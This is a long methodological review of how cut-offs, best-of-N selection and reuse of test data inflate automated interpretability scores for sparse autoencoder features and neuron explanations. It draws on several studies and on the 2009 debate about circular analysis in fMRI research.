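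In the draw experiment, the full-sample mean score on Pythia is 0.618, and a cut-off one standard deviation above it would be 0.674. The features that passed would have a mean score of 0.703, which would fall to 0.633 when they were scored again. A cut-off of 0.80 would be more than three standard deviations above the full-sample mean, so hardly any feature would pass.

### A new draw also brings a new explanation

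The explainer wrote a new explanation for each draw from the ten passages it received, so the 0.18 describes how well a feature's score holds up when researchers repeat the whole procedure. Fresh scoring keeps the explanation and changes only the test, so an explanation better than the explainer usually writes for that feature keeps its advantage. As estimates of what fresh scoring would show, 0.18 is therefore probably too low and the fall to 0.69 probably too large.

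The paraphrase experiment, by contrast, overstates reliability because it reuses the same test passages, and any that happen to suit the original explanation will suit the paraphrases too. Its reliability of 0.82 for Pythia would put the mean on fresh scoring at 0.84. The right value for that mean is probably between 0.69 and 0.84.

The explainer experiment gives some reason to favour the lower end. On Pythia, explanations by different explainers were less alike than explanations from different draws, with an average cosine similarity (a measure of closeness in meaning, at most 1) of 0.853 against 0.892. Yet detection's reliability was still 0.75 when different explainers' explanations were scored on the same passages. So the new passages probably lowered reliability more than the new explanations did. This argument relies on a rather blunt measure, though. One Apertus feature had explanations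 about headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly code, and their average similarity was still 0.814.

Van der Ben and colleagues also blame the test passages, and their main example is a Pythia feature about algebra. Its five explanations were nearly identical and its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. However, in four of the five draws, its simulation score was within 0.1 of the average for all features. Most of its variation therefore came from changes in that average between draws, and only the 0.73 needs a cause specific to this feature.

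Chen kept the explanations fixed and found much better agreement, with correlations of about 0.9 between halves of the same set of passages. If that held for fresh passages of the same kind, only about a tenth of the rise from a cut-off would be luck. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns ratings instead of text. When Chen ran it twice on identical inputs, the two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.99, so nearly all the noise came from the choice of passages.

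Several differences might explain the gap between the two studies. Chen's scorer made a prediction for every token. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their simulation metric in the same way, but their printed prompt has the scorer give one number per passage, which would leave far fewer numbers to correlate. The features, models and scorers also differed. Still, Chen's result shows that reliability need not be poor when the explanation stays the same.

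Best-of-N selection would be less dependable, even with the same scorer. Most of Chen's 49 features had two explanations on Neuronpedia, and a few had three or four. When the explanations were scored separately on two halves of the same set of passages, the top-scoring explanation differed for 25% to 31% of the features, compared with about 52% expected from random choices.

### What the measurements leave open

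Low reliability across corpora may reflect real differences between the corpora rather than a fault in the scoring. A feature that responds to programming may have a clear meaning in GitHub code and hardly any in Wikipedia, so its score should differ. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. For simulation, they report a top-ten overlap between these two corpora of 0.68 times chance on both models. But 0.68 is also their average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, and that average is 0.97 on Apertus, so the figure may not be specific to the Pile and C4.

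Their main question was whether scores can distinguish between kinds of SAE. Across the three designs they compared, the four changes in procedure together accounted for more variation than the choice of design, for every metric on both models. For detection on Pythia, the corpus accounted for 60% of the variation they analysed, the draw for 20% and the design for 1%. On Apertus, the design accounted for 15%. They describe these percentages as approximate because they did not test every combination of conditions.

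The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, with 100 to 267 features per condition, so other scorers or layers could give quite different reliabilities. It is also unclear whether the test passages were separate from those used to write the explanations. The paper describes the test passages as held out, but also says that the ten passages with the strongest activity were used both to write the explanation and as the active passages in the detection test. If they were the same passages, an explanation could score well by fitting the examples it was written from.

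### The stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking the stability of scores before interpreting them. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times, changing one factor. By default they change the draw, because it takes the fewest resources to repeat and is often the least stable factor. They then calculate the intraclass correlation and the top-k lift. As a minimum condition, the correlation should reach 0.5 and the lift should reach 2.

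Under a new draw, none of the four metrics reached 0.5 on either model. The lift requirement is much weaker. With 239 features, a lift of 2 corresponds to less than one shared feature in two lists of ten, so a metric can meet it even when a second draw replaces nearly the whole list.

For studies that use a cut-off, the check would be more useful if it kept each explanation and drew only new test passages. The intraclass correlation would then be the reliability that the formula requires.

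## Independent tests of explanations that passed a cut-off

Scoring explanations again removes the effect of luck but not errors that repeat, such as a wrong claim about text that the test rarely includes. Finding those errors requires a different test, and several studies have run one on explanations or features with high scores.

### The Stanford audit

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, used OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. It counted about 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8 and drew 300 of them at random. OpenAI had announced only that over 1,000 reached this cut-off. With the count of 1,700, the retained share is nearer 0.6% than 0.3%.

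The test treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. It used two sets of sentences per neuron to check for the two ways such a claim can fail. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. If the neuron was inactive on many of them, the explanation was too broad. The second set came from searching a large collection of text for words on which the neuron was active. GPT-3.5 judged whether each word fit the explanation, and if many did not, the explanation was incomplete.

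A manual check found that over 95% of the sentences were valid, and the wrong and ambiguous ones were removed. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in a token, so a simple program handled the explanations about spelling instead.

Two fractions summarise the result:

- precision = (fitting words that activated the neuron) / (all fitting words)
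- recall = (fitting words that activated the neuron) / (all words that activated the neuron)

Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50. On average, the neuron was inactive on about a third of the words that should have activated it, and half of the test words that did activate it were outside the explanation. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons averaged 0.00, so the real explanations did contain information about their neurons.

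One neuron had the explanation "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". The days that did not activate it had no "on" before them. The neuron therefore probably responds to certain words that follow "on", of which days of the week are common examples.

Another neuron, explained as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on "major" and "enormous" as on "minor" and "tiny". Huang and colleagues looked through 100 explanations with errors of this second type and found at least six that involved opposites. In most of the others, the extra words had something in common with each other but not with the explanation, as one would expect if the neuron responds to several concepts and the explanation covers only one.

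Faint activity explains little of the shortfall in these figures. The audit counted any activity above zero, giving faint responses the same weight as strong ones, whereas OpenAI's correlation depends mostly on strong activity. But when Huang and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which for a single neuron amounts to choosing the activity level that best separates words that fit the explanation from the rest, mean F1 rose only to 0.60.

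The probe raised the score of the random pairings more, to 0.29, so the comparison with 0.00 makes the explanations look rather too good. When the probe combined 16 neurons with similar explanations, it reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

### Why the errors did not lower the scores

OpenAI's score for a neuron came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The five strong excerpts contain "2000", so they agree with the explanation. The error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

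1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the probability is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, this explanation can get a perfect score, but its precision is only 0.50 on a test where both years appear equally often.

Scoring the explanations again on new excerpts would hardly help to find the error. After 100 rescorings, each with five new random excerpts, there would still be a 61% chance that "2001" had never appeared. If it had, it would probably have lowered only one or two of the 100 scores. The mean score of the retained explanations could therefore barely fall on rescoring even if much of what they claimed was false. The audit finds the error easily because its test words come from the explanation itself.

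How much such an error matters depends on how the explanation is used. Both years are rare, so the explanation makes few mistakes on ordinary text. But if the two years are equally common, it is wrong half the time when it predicts activity, and someone searching for a feature would rely on those predictions.

### Changing the neurons

An explanation may describe a neuron's activity correctly without showing that the model uses the neuron for anything, so the neuron's use needs a separate test. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives the example of a feature that predicts a text's sentiment but may not contribute to the model's own decision about sentiment.

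Huang and colleagues tested the second kind of claim on about 80,000 explanations about a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and places. For example, to test the explanation that a group of neurons represents years, they run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record the activity of those neurons. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neurons' activity with the recorded values. If the neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. They measure success as the share of 256 such pairs in which the answer changes as predicted.

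They ranked neurons by explanation score and replaced the activity of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. In most tasks, this had about the same effect as replacing the activity of randomly chosen neurons. Neurons explained as responding to numbers did somewhat better than random ones, but even for numbers, choosing neurons by directly measuring how closely their activity followed the relevant words worked much better.

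The scores were therefore almost useless for choosing which neurons to edit. But this is a hard test for OpenAI's explanations, because they describe only when a neuron is active. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, so part of the problem is probably that individual neurons are too small a unit.

### What a sample of high scorers leaves open

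All 300 explanations in the first test had passed the cut-off. Their mean F1 of 0.56 is poor for explanations that are supposed to be among the best, but the test didn't measure the mean for the other 99.4%. The cut-off would be very useful if that mean were 0.10, but nearly worthless if it were 0.55.

Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between the original score and F1. That looks like evidence that the score has nothing to do with quality, but they calculated it only among explanations that scored between 0.8 and 1. When a group is selected for high values of a variable, the variable has little room left to vary, and its correlation with anything else usually shrinks. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the relationship is linear and the scores are normally distributed, the correlation within the selected group is

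ρ′ = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here ρ is the correlation over all neurons, and u is the standard deviation of scores among the neurons that passed the cut-off, divided by the standard deviation of all scores. For the top 0.6% of a normal distribution, u is 0.297. A correlation of 0.5 over all neurons would shrink to 0.17 among the neurons that passed.

In the same example, the cut-off would still work very well. The average score in the top 0.6% is 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the average F1 in that group would be half as far above the mean for all neurons, at 1.4 standard deviations. A score can therefore be good at separating the best explanations from the rest but almost useless for ranking the best ones.

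However, range restriction does not fully account for the correlation of −0.1. With 300 explanations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, which excludes 0.17. Either the correlation over all neurons is well below 0.5, or the relationship flattens out at high scores, perhaps because an explanation that fits the strongest excerpts can't score much higher on OpenAI's test. Finding out which is true would require testing a sample of low-scoring explanations on the same two sets of sentences.

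### Comparisons with human judgement

A more recent study, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), includes features on both sides of a cut-off. It presents a tool for inspecting SAE features and reports a trial with three interpretability researchers on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had written explanations for each feature, and each explanation had fuzzing, detection and semantic similarity scores. One author labelled 233 features, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, as a standard of comparison.

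Kim and colleagues then checked how the cut-offs would have classed features without any human judgement. The cut-offs classed 84% of the well-explained features as well explained, but also 58% of the noisy features, whose active passages share no recognisable pattern. In a set with equal numbers of both kinds, filtering would raise the share of well-explained features only slightly, from 50% to about 59%.

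The cut-off for explanations was very lenient, at an average score of 0.35, which is below the nominal chance level. A stricter cut-off would have let through fewer noisy features, but also fewer good ones. The 233 features were also not a random sample, because, by design, the tool had shown the researchers many ambiguous cases. The labels may not have been fully independent of the scores either, because the author and Claude worked from the same display as the researchers, which includes the scores.

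The researchers identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, which was better than the cut-offs, but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, which was worse. These figures include labels that a classifier extrapolated from each researcher's judgements. The researchers' agreement with each other was only moderate to substantial (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.48 to 0.66), and they differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained. Replacing a score with one person's judgement would therefore add a new source of noise.

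Human ratings can miss the same errors as automatic scores. In most crowd-sourced evaluations, people see only the inputs on which a neuron is most active and rate how well the explanation fits them, so an explanation can get full marks even if it also covers many inputs on which the neuron is inactive. In *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between explanation and activity over all inputs, and choose the most informative images for people to label.

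They evaluated 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two image models, so their results are full-sample means and don't compare high scorers with low ones. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), the five methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.19. That version reports that the methods' ranking was stable across automatic and human evaluation. But one of its two ways of combining human ratings starts from the predictions of SigLIP, which also did the automatic scoring, so some agreement is built in. With the other, one method rose from fourth to second place for one of the image models.

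### High scores and low sensitivity

SAE features can fail to activate on text that seems to be exactly the kind they respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure how often this happens. They show a language model 15 passages in which a feature is active and ask for new passages of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages that activate it. This resembles precision in the Stanford audit, but an inaccurate explanation cannot lower it because the language model isn't given one.

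One study compared sensitivity with an automated interpretability score for 2,061 features of an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less and eight at zero. Three of those eight may have had zero sensitivity because the new passages began with the words that should have activated the feature, so there was no earlier context.

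Human judges rated passages without knowing where they came from, to test whether the language model had written unsuitable ones. Passages that failed to activate a high-scoring feature were nearly as convincing as those that succeeded. The judges found 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that activated it.

Ten passages is a small sample. A feature that activates on 70% of new passages in the long run has a 15% chance of activating on five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 features are probably better than they appear. Luck is a less plausible explanation for a score of zero, because even a feature that activates on 30% of new passages in the long run would score zero only about 3% of the time.

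An insensitive feature can have an excellent score. A researcher on Kim and colleagues' team found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. An explanation about words beginning with "sta" would fit every active passage. It would be wrong only about passages with "state", and a test with randomly chosen inactive passages may include few of them. As with "2001", a retest on new random passages would usually confirm the score.

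Unlike the Stanford audit, Tian and colleagues' study covers the whole range of scores. Features with higher scores tended to be more sensitive, but the correlation was weak (0.24). A different filter had already cut the sample from 10,000 features to 2,061 by removing features that were active too rarely and features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. The second group probably included many insensitive features, so low sensitivity may be more common in the SAE as a whole than in the sample.

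There is some evidence about which features are most at risk. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features stay active when a passage is paraphrased, using SAEs that allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. As they raised that number from 32 to 128, average sensitivity among the less common features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. These features often only just made it into the active set, so a small change in wording was enough for another feature to displace them. However, some of them may respond to particular words, and those features should become inactive when a paraphrase removes the words.

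A cut-off can also remove features worth keeping. Tian and colleagues found that most features with high sensitivity but low scores seemed interpretable, and they attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation. If that is right, scoring these features again would recover many of them, since few would score low twice by chance.

But the examples can share a recognisable pattern that the written explanation fails to describe. In preliminary trials, adding automatic explanations to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general. The cut-off may therefore be correctly rejecting some bad explanations of good features, and the remedy would be to write better explanations.

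### One explanation for many features

An accurate explanation of one feature can fit a hundred others equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features across two language models, and 82% of all features shared their label with at least one other. On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among about seven equally likely features.

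People wrote these labels, so the numbers don't apply directly to automatic explanations. The most frequent labels nearly all concern singular and plural, and a collection that concentrates on one subject will repeat its labels more than a random sample would. But McCann counted only identical labels as repeats, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different. McCann expects automatic explanations to overlap more than human ones but did not test this. Automatic explanations are often a sentence long, so exact repeats may well be rarer even if many explanations mean nearly the same thing.

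McCann also proves that if two features have the same explanation and are active on the same test passages, their detection scores must be equal. If the features were active on exactly the same text everywhere, no description of when they are active could distinguish them. The practical problem arises when they differ only on passages that the test doesn't include, because both can then pass a strict cut-off with the same explanation, and somebody who searches a catalogue for that explanation can't tell which feature to use.

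McCann proposes a discrimination score to expose such cases. For each feature, the researcher finds the eight others with the most similar activity and collects pairs of passages, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only its neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer, given the explanation, rates the first passage as more likely to activate the feature. An explanation that fits both features equally well gets about 0.5, even if it does well on detection. With four pairs per neighbour, the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection, and McCann has not yet tried it on real explanations.

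McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. That would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009. This seems far too harsh, because several layers of a model may represent plural nouns, and the label is no less accurate for any of them.

A less drastic change to the usual test is to choose harder inactive passages. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that selecting inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones is better at revealing explanations that are too broad. For the neuron that is active only on "2000", a sentence about 2001 would be an obvious choice.

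Testing on harder passages still wouldn't show whether the feature reflects anything the SAE learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which some components stayed random. The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the trained SAEs and 0.87 for the partly random ones. A typical feature from the partly random versions would therefore pass a cut-off of 0.80, and would probably pass again on fresh scoring. Such baselines, like the rules Chen found to score well without using the explanation, show how high a score can be for reasons unrelated to what a study is meant to measure.

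## How published studies filter, and what they should disclose

A reader who sees only a published average cannot rescore the explanations or try them on harder text, so they rely on the authors to state which features the average covers. Eight studies from 2026 handle this very differently, but because they were chosen for this report, they cannot show how common each practice is. None of them uses as its headline figure the average score of explanations that passed a cut-off on that same score. The selection is less direct, and a reader can miss it even where the authors state it openly.

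### Filters before scoring

A study can lose most of its features before scoring begins. Van der Ben and colleagues drew 2,000 features of Apertus-8B at random, and only 264 were active in at least one of their four corpora, each with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Requiring at least ten active passages would have left 130, a further loss of 51%. Of the 300 features they drew from Pythia-160M, 258 were active and 143 had at least ten active passages. They accepted features with fewer than ten, but their averages still cover only 86% of the sampled features for Pythia-160M and 13% for Apertus-8B.

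Their comparison of corpora used only features that were active in all four, which left 189 for Apertus. The choice of corpus affects which features they can score, and they call this "a small selection bias". That seems fair for comparing corpora, since every corpus is scored on the same features. But the filter removes any feature that responds only to source code, because it is never active in Wikipedia text. The scores of such features would probably have varied most between corpora, so the filter may have made the scores look more stable than they are.

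The name a study gives to an activity filter can also mislead. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an SAE on whichever layer matters most for each token's prediction, and compares it with several existing kinds of SAE. Following an earlier study's protocol, they kept features whose activity exceeded 15 and that had at least four active contexts. They call these "interpretable features", although nobody had yet tried to interpret them. GPT-4o then rated 100 random features from each pool on a scale of 1 to 5 for how clear a pattern each feature's active contexts shared.

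Each SAE has 16,384 features. The filter kept 5,319 (32%) for ScopeSAE, 2,916 (18%) for TopK, a standard type, and 2,784 (17%) for RouteSAE, another method that chooses among layers. In the evaluation text, 99.8% of ScopeSAE's features and 97.0% of TopK's were active at least once, so the filter mostly removed weak or rarely active features rather than dead ones.

ScopeSAE's average rating was 4.44 and TopK's was 4.15. Because the filter did not use the ratings, these averages should be accurate for the pools, apart from sampling error. But they barely constrain the averages for the whole SAEs. If every feature outside the pools had been rated 1, the full averages would be 2.1 for ScopeSAE and 1.6 for TopK, and if every one had been rated 5, both would be about 4.8. Rating another 100 features from outside each pool would have taken little extra work and given a good estimate of the full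 averages.

### A cut-off of 17 features or 61

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, are unusually open about their filters. Boltz-1 predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids, and each SAE feature is active at certain positions in the chain. Their main test, which involves no explanation, gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 five stretches of protein, four in which the feature is active and one intruder, and has it pick the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

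Jedryszek and Crook drew 150 features from a middling-to-low range of activity, and 141 passed a check on how often they were active. Of these, 17 (12%) reached an accuracy of 0.5, which is how they define interpretable. Their released code also has an "interpretable" flag, which requires only that a feature does better than guessing at the 5% significance level. It marks 61 features (43%), about seven of which could be due to chance alone.

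Both definitions are reasonable. The flag is evidence that a feature's contexts have something in common, and the cut-off requires the common element to be fairly obvious. But a reader who takes the flag from the code and the description from the paper would think the strict definition admits more than three times as many features as it does. Jedryszek and Crook say they fixed the 0.5 cut-off in advance, and they repeat one of their main analyses with cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6.

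They also give the accuracy over all 5,640 trials, 0.343, which is close to a full-sample mean because most features had a similar number of trials. The 17 features that passed the cut-off averaged between 0.5 and 1, so the other 124 must have averaged between about 0.25 and 0.32. As a group, the rejected features still did better than guessing, and the cut-off did not separate features with a pattern from features without one.

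The cut-off also did not separate them precisely. A typical feature had 42 trials, so one with a long-run accuracy of 0.42 would reach 0.5 nearly one time in five. One feature scored 0.42 and therefore failed. According to its explanation, it responds where a protein binds zinc. Jedryszek and Crook checked this against a database of known binding sites and found that the feature was active at such sites about six times as often as expected from its preferred amino acids.

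They checked the explanations of the 17 passing features in the same way. All the claims about which amino acids a feature responds to were correct, as were 11 of the 16 testable claims about the surrounding context. Selection on noise should not have inflated these results much, because the intruder test doesn't use the explanation, so luck in that test is unlikely to carry over to the check of the explanations. The explainer had seen some of the database's annotations, but leaving out the proteins they described didn't change any verdict. The explainer had written explanations for all 141 features, but for the rejected ones there is only the zinc explanation to go by.

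A high score on this test mostly means that a feature consistently highlights the same amino acid, so the cut-off also favours features of that kind. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted picked the intruder slightly more often than Claude did (0.363 against 0.343), and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule.

### Choosing where to look

Jedryszek and Crook are open about how they chose their 141 features. They wanted to know whether stable features, which reappear when the SAE is trained again from a different random start, are easier to interpret. They found no difference in their first comparison. In a broader sample they did find one, but partly because features for single amino acids are both stable and easy to recognise. They then switched to the range of activity where a measure that needs less computation had already shown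 the effect.

In that range, nine of the 17 stable features passed the intruder test, compared with eight of the other 124. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but its size applies only to this range, which they chose knowing that stability helps there. On the less resource-intensive measure, stability made no difference among the most active fifth of features within each layer. They tell readers to interpret the numbers with these limits in mind. If they had described only the final sample, readers would have had no reason to doubt that the effect was general.

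Selecting among study designs is hard to correct for afterwards, because a table of scores doesn't show that two earlier designs gave different answers. With a score cut-off, anyone who has the full set of scores can recompute the average.

### Filtering on interest

Filtering on a second rating can confuse a comparison if only one side is filtered. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They ran game transcripts through a separate model with an SAE of about 262,000 features, looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training, and had an explainer describe the promising ones. A model then rated each feature from 1 to 5 for how much it helps in understanding the players. The researchers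 dropped features rated below 3 and grouped the rest by meaning.

To test the results, Yan and colleagues gave language models two short samples of text and asked which came from later in training, with and without the explanation as a hint. The hint helped significantly for 26 of 29 grouped features (90%) but only 9 of 20 single features (45%). They credit the grouping, but their methods section describes the interest filter as a step in the grouping, and the 20 single features were drawn at random from 200 that apparently had not been filtered. Some of the gap could therefore come from removing dull features rather than from combining the others. The methods section states the filter's rule but not how many features it removed. Results for single features rated 3 or more would have separated the two effects.

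Yan and colleagues made a second selection in the same study. They calculated eight versions of each feature's correlation with training time and took the high scorers as candidates. They then tested whether the candidates help to tell early text from late text. Unless they say otherwise, all their analyses use one set of 900 game records, so the test text probably came from the same records as the correlations. If so, a feature that rose over training in those records by chance would have an advantage in the test. This applies to both grouped and single features, so it could inflate both percentages without explaining the difference between them.

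Another weakness of interest ratings is that, in the study's experiments with people, even features that seemed interesting and helpful could be "worse than useless" for an actual task. Three experts also judged whether individual features were helpful, and the automatic rating predicted their judgement 75% of the time. Filtering on this rating makes a list more appealing, but not necessarily more accurate.

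### Revising until the explanation passes

Selection can also take place inside the method, where it leaves the number of features unchanged. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that writes three explanations for each SAE feature. One says what activates the feature, another says how the model's output changes when the feature is amplified, and a third says how the two are connected. Each has its own pass mark:

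- For the input explanation, at least 80% of the texts that should activate the feature do so, and at least 80% of similar texts that should not activate it leave it inactive.
- For the output explanation, the score is at least 0.5.
- For the connection, a model gives a rating of at least 4 out of 5.

If any of them fails, the agent looks at the scores, gathers more evidence and revises, for up to ten rounds. All 100 features in the main comparison count towards the averages, so there is no retained share to disclose. But the agent can stop when the scores are good, which has the same effect as best-of-N. Suppose an inadequate explanation has a 20% chance of passing any one round by luck. If the rounds are independent, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten.

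The input score rose from 82.1% to 91.4% during revision. Some of this gain is surely real, because the agent learns from its errors, but if the 91.4% comes from the same measurements that ended the revision, some is also luck. A second language model agreed with 87.1% of the pass decisions for output explanations and 80.4% of those for connections. It judged the same evidence, so this checks the judge's decisions but not whether the evidence happened to be favourable. Scoring the final explanations afresh would require new texts.

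The number of attempts also matters when comparing the agent with other methods. The agent's output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an existing method that does not revise, but the agent used about 157 times as many tokens per feature. Liu and colleagues print the token counts next to the scores, so readers can at least weigh the difference in quality against the extra tokens.

Another of their figures does depend on a subset of features. The abstract reports that for 70.7% of features "with reliable endpoint interpretations", what activates the feature and what it promotes have different meanings, but it does not give the number of features that qualified. If half of all features qualified, the finding would cover about 35% of all features, and the result for the half that didn't qualify would be unknown. The restriction is sensible, since comparing two unreliable explanations would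 be pointless, but readers need the count to interpret the percentage.

Liu and colleagues' averaging method also raises the input score slightly. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of intended texts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that do not. They first average each rate over all features and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. If one feature is active on every text and another is never active, each has one rate of 1 and one of 0, so each scores 0, but the combined score is 0.5. The combined score is never lower than the average of the individual scores, and it is higher whenever some features do worse on intended texts and others do worse on near misses.

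By contrast, best-of-N selection does not inflate a score that has no noise. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text that produces a given pattern of activity in another model. They generated 64 texts per target and reported the best of 1, 8 and 64. In one experiment, the similarity to the target rose from 0.80 for a single text to 0.87 for the best of 64. Running the chosen text through the network again would give the same 0.87, so all of the increase is real. Reporting all three figures still matters, because readers should compare a competing method that gets one attempt with the 0.80.

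### Keeping the failures in the average

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, show that a study can do without a cut-off. They compared ordinary SAEs with ones that read whole stretches of text instead of single tokens. For each SAE, they tested 1,000 explanations on four active and four inactive contexts each. They scored each explanation by the harmonic mean of its success rates on the two kinds of context, then averaged all 1,000 scores. An explanation that matches none of the active contexts scores 0 and stays in the average.

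This rule is harsher than it may appear. An explanation so narrow that the scorer always answers no gets 0 here, but it would get 0.5 on balanced accuracy because the scorer is right about every inactive context. Random guessing would average about 0.43 under this rule, compared with 0.5 on balanced accuracy. The scores can therefore be compared with each other but not with detection scores.

With only eight contexts per explanation, a cut-off on these scores would select heavily on luck. Wang and colleagues also count how many features represent a high-level concept rather than a particular word or punctuation mark. A feature passes if at least six of ten strong contexts share such a concept, and the denominator is again every feature in a random sample of 1,000. In one of the new SAEs, 34.8% of features passed, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary one, a difference of about nine standard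 errors. The finding is the share of features that passed, so the study does not need to report their average quality.

If a study has a good reason to examine only selected features, a random control group shows how the selection affected the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the 50 features whose removal most damages a model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start. Of 50 features chosen at random, only about 27 had no counterpart, so something about the most important features made them less reproducible. Without this comparison, the first result would look like proof that SAE features in general depend on the random start.

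Delisle and Tan traced this to a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variance in the model's activity. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different handful of features. When Delisle and Tan removed it before training, most of the top 50 features did recur. Their study does not concern explanation scores, but its design would suit a study that does. A study that explains only the most important or most stable features could also explain an equal number of random ones and publish both averages.

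| Study | What was selected | Retained share | Figure for the unselected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Features active at least once, before scoring | 86% for Pythia and 13% for Apertus, from published counts | None, since inactive features cannot be scored |
| Zeng and colleagues | Features active enough, before scoring | 17% to 32%, from published counts | None for the whole SAE |
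| Jedryszek and Crook | Features with an intruder accuracy of at least 0.5 | 12% | 0.343 over all trials |
| Yan and colleagues | Features rated at least 3 for interest, before grouping | Rule stated without a count | None in the main comparison |
| Liu and colleagues | Explanations, over up to ten rounds of revision | 100% of features | Input score of 82.1% before revision |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues | Best of up to 64 texts | 100% of targets in each test | Score of a single text |
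| Wang and colleagues | Nothing, on the score | 100% of the sample | The reported average |
| Delisle and Tan | The 50 most important features | 50 features per SAE | Rate for the whole SAE |

### The same problem in brain imaging

Brain imaging researchers argued publicly about this in 2009. A scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, and in many studies, researchers looked for voxels whose activity correlated with a personality trait or an emotion. They calculated the correlation for every voxel, then reported the average of only the correlations above a cut-off.

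Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that published correlations were often above 0.8, higher than the reliability of brain scans and personality questionnaires should allow. With plausible reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, even a perfect underlying relationship would give a measured correlation of only about 0.75. The methods sections rarely explained how the correlations were calculated, so the team surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles. More than half confirmed that they had averaged only the voxels that passed a cut-off.

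Suppose a study scans 16 people and measures 10,000 voxels, none of which is related to the trait. By chance, about 70 voxels will correlate with the trait above 0.6, so their average correlation must also be above 0.6.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) found the problem well beyond personality research. They reviewed 134 imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. In 42% of them, at least one analysis selected data and then measured an effect in the same data without keeping the two steps independent. Another 14% gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommended selecting with one part of the data and measuring with another. For explanations, this means scoring the selected ones again on data that wasn't used to select them.

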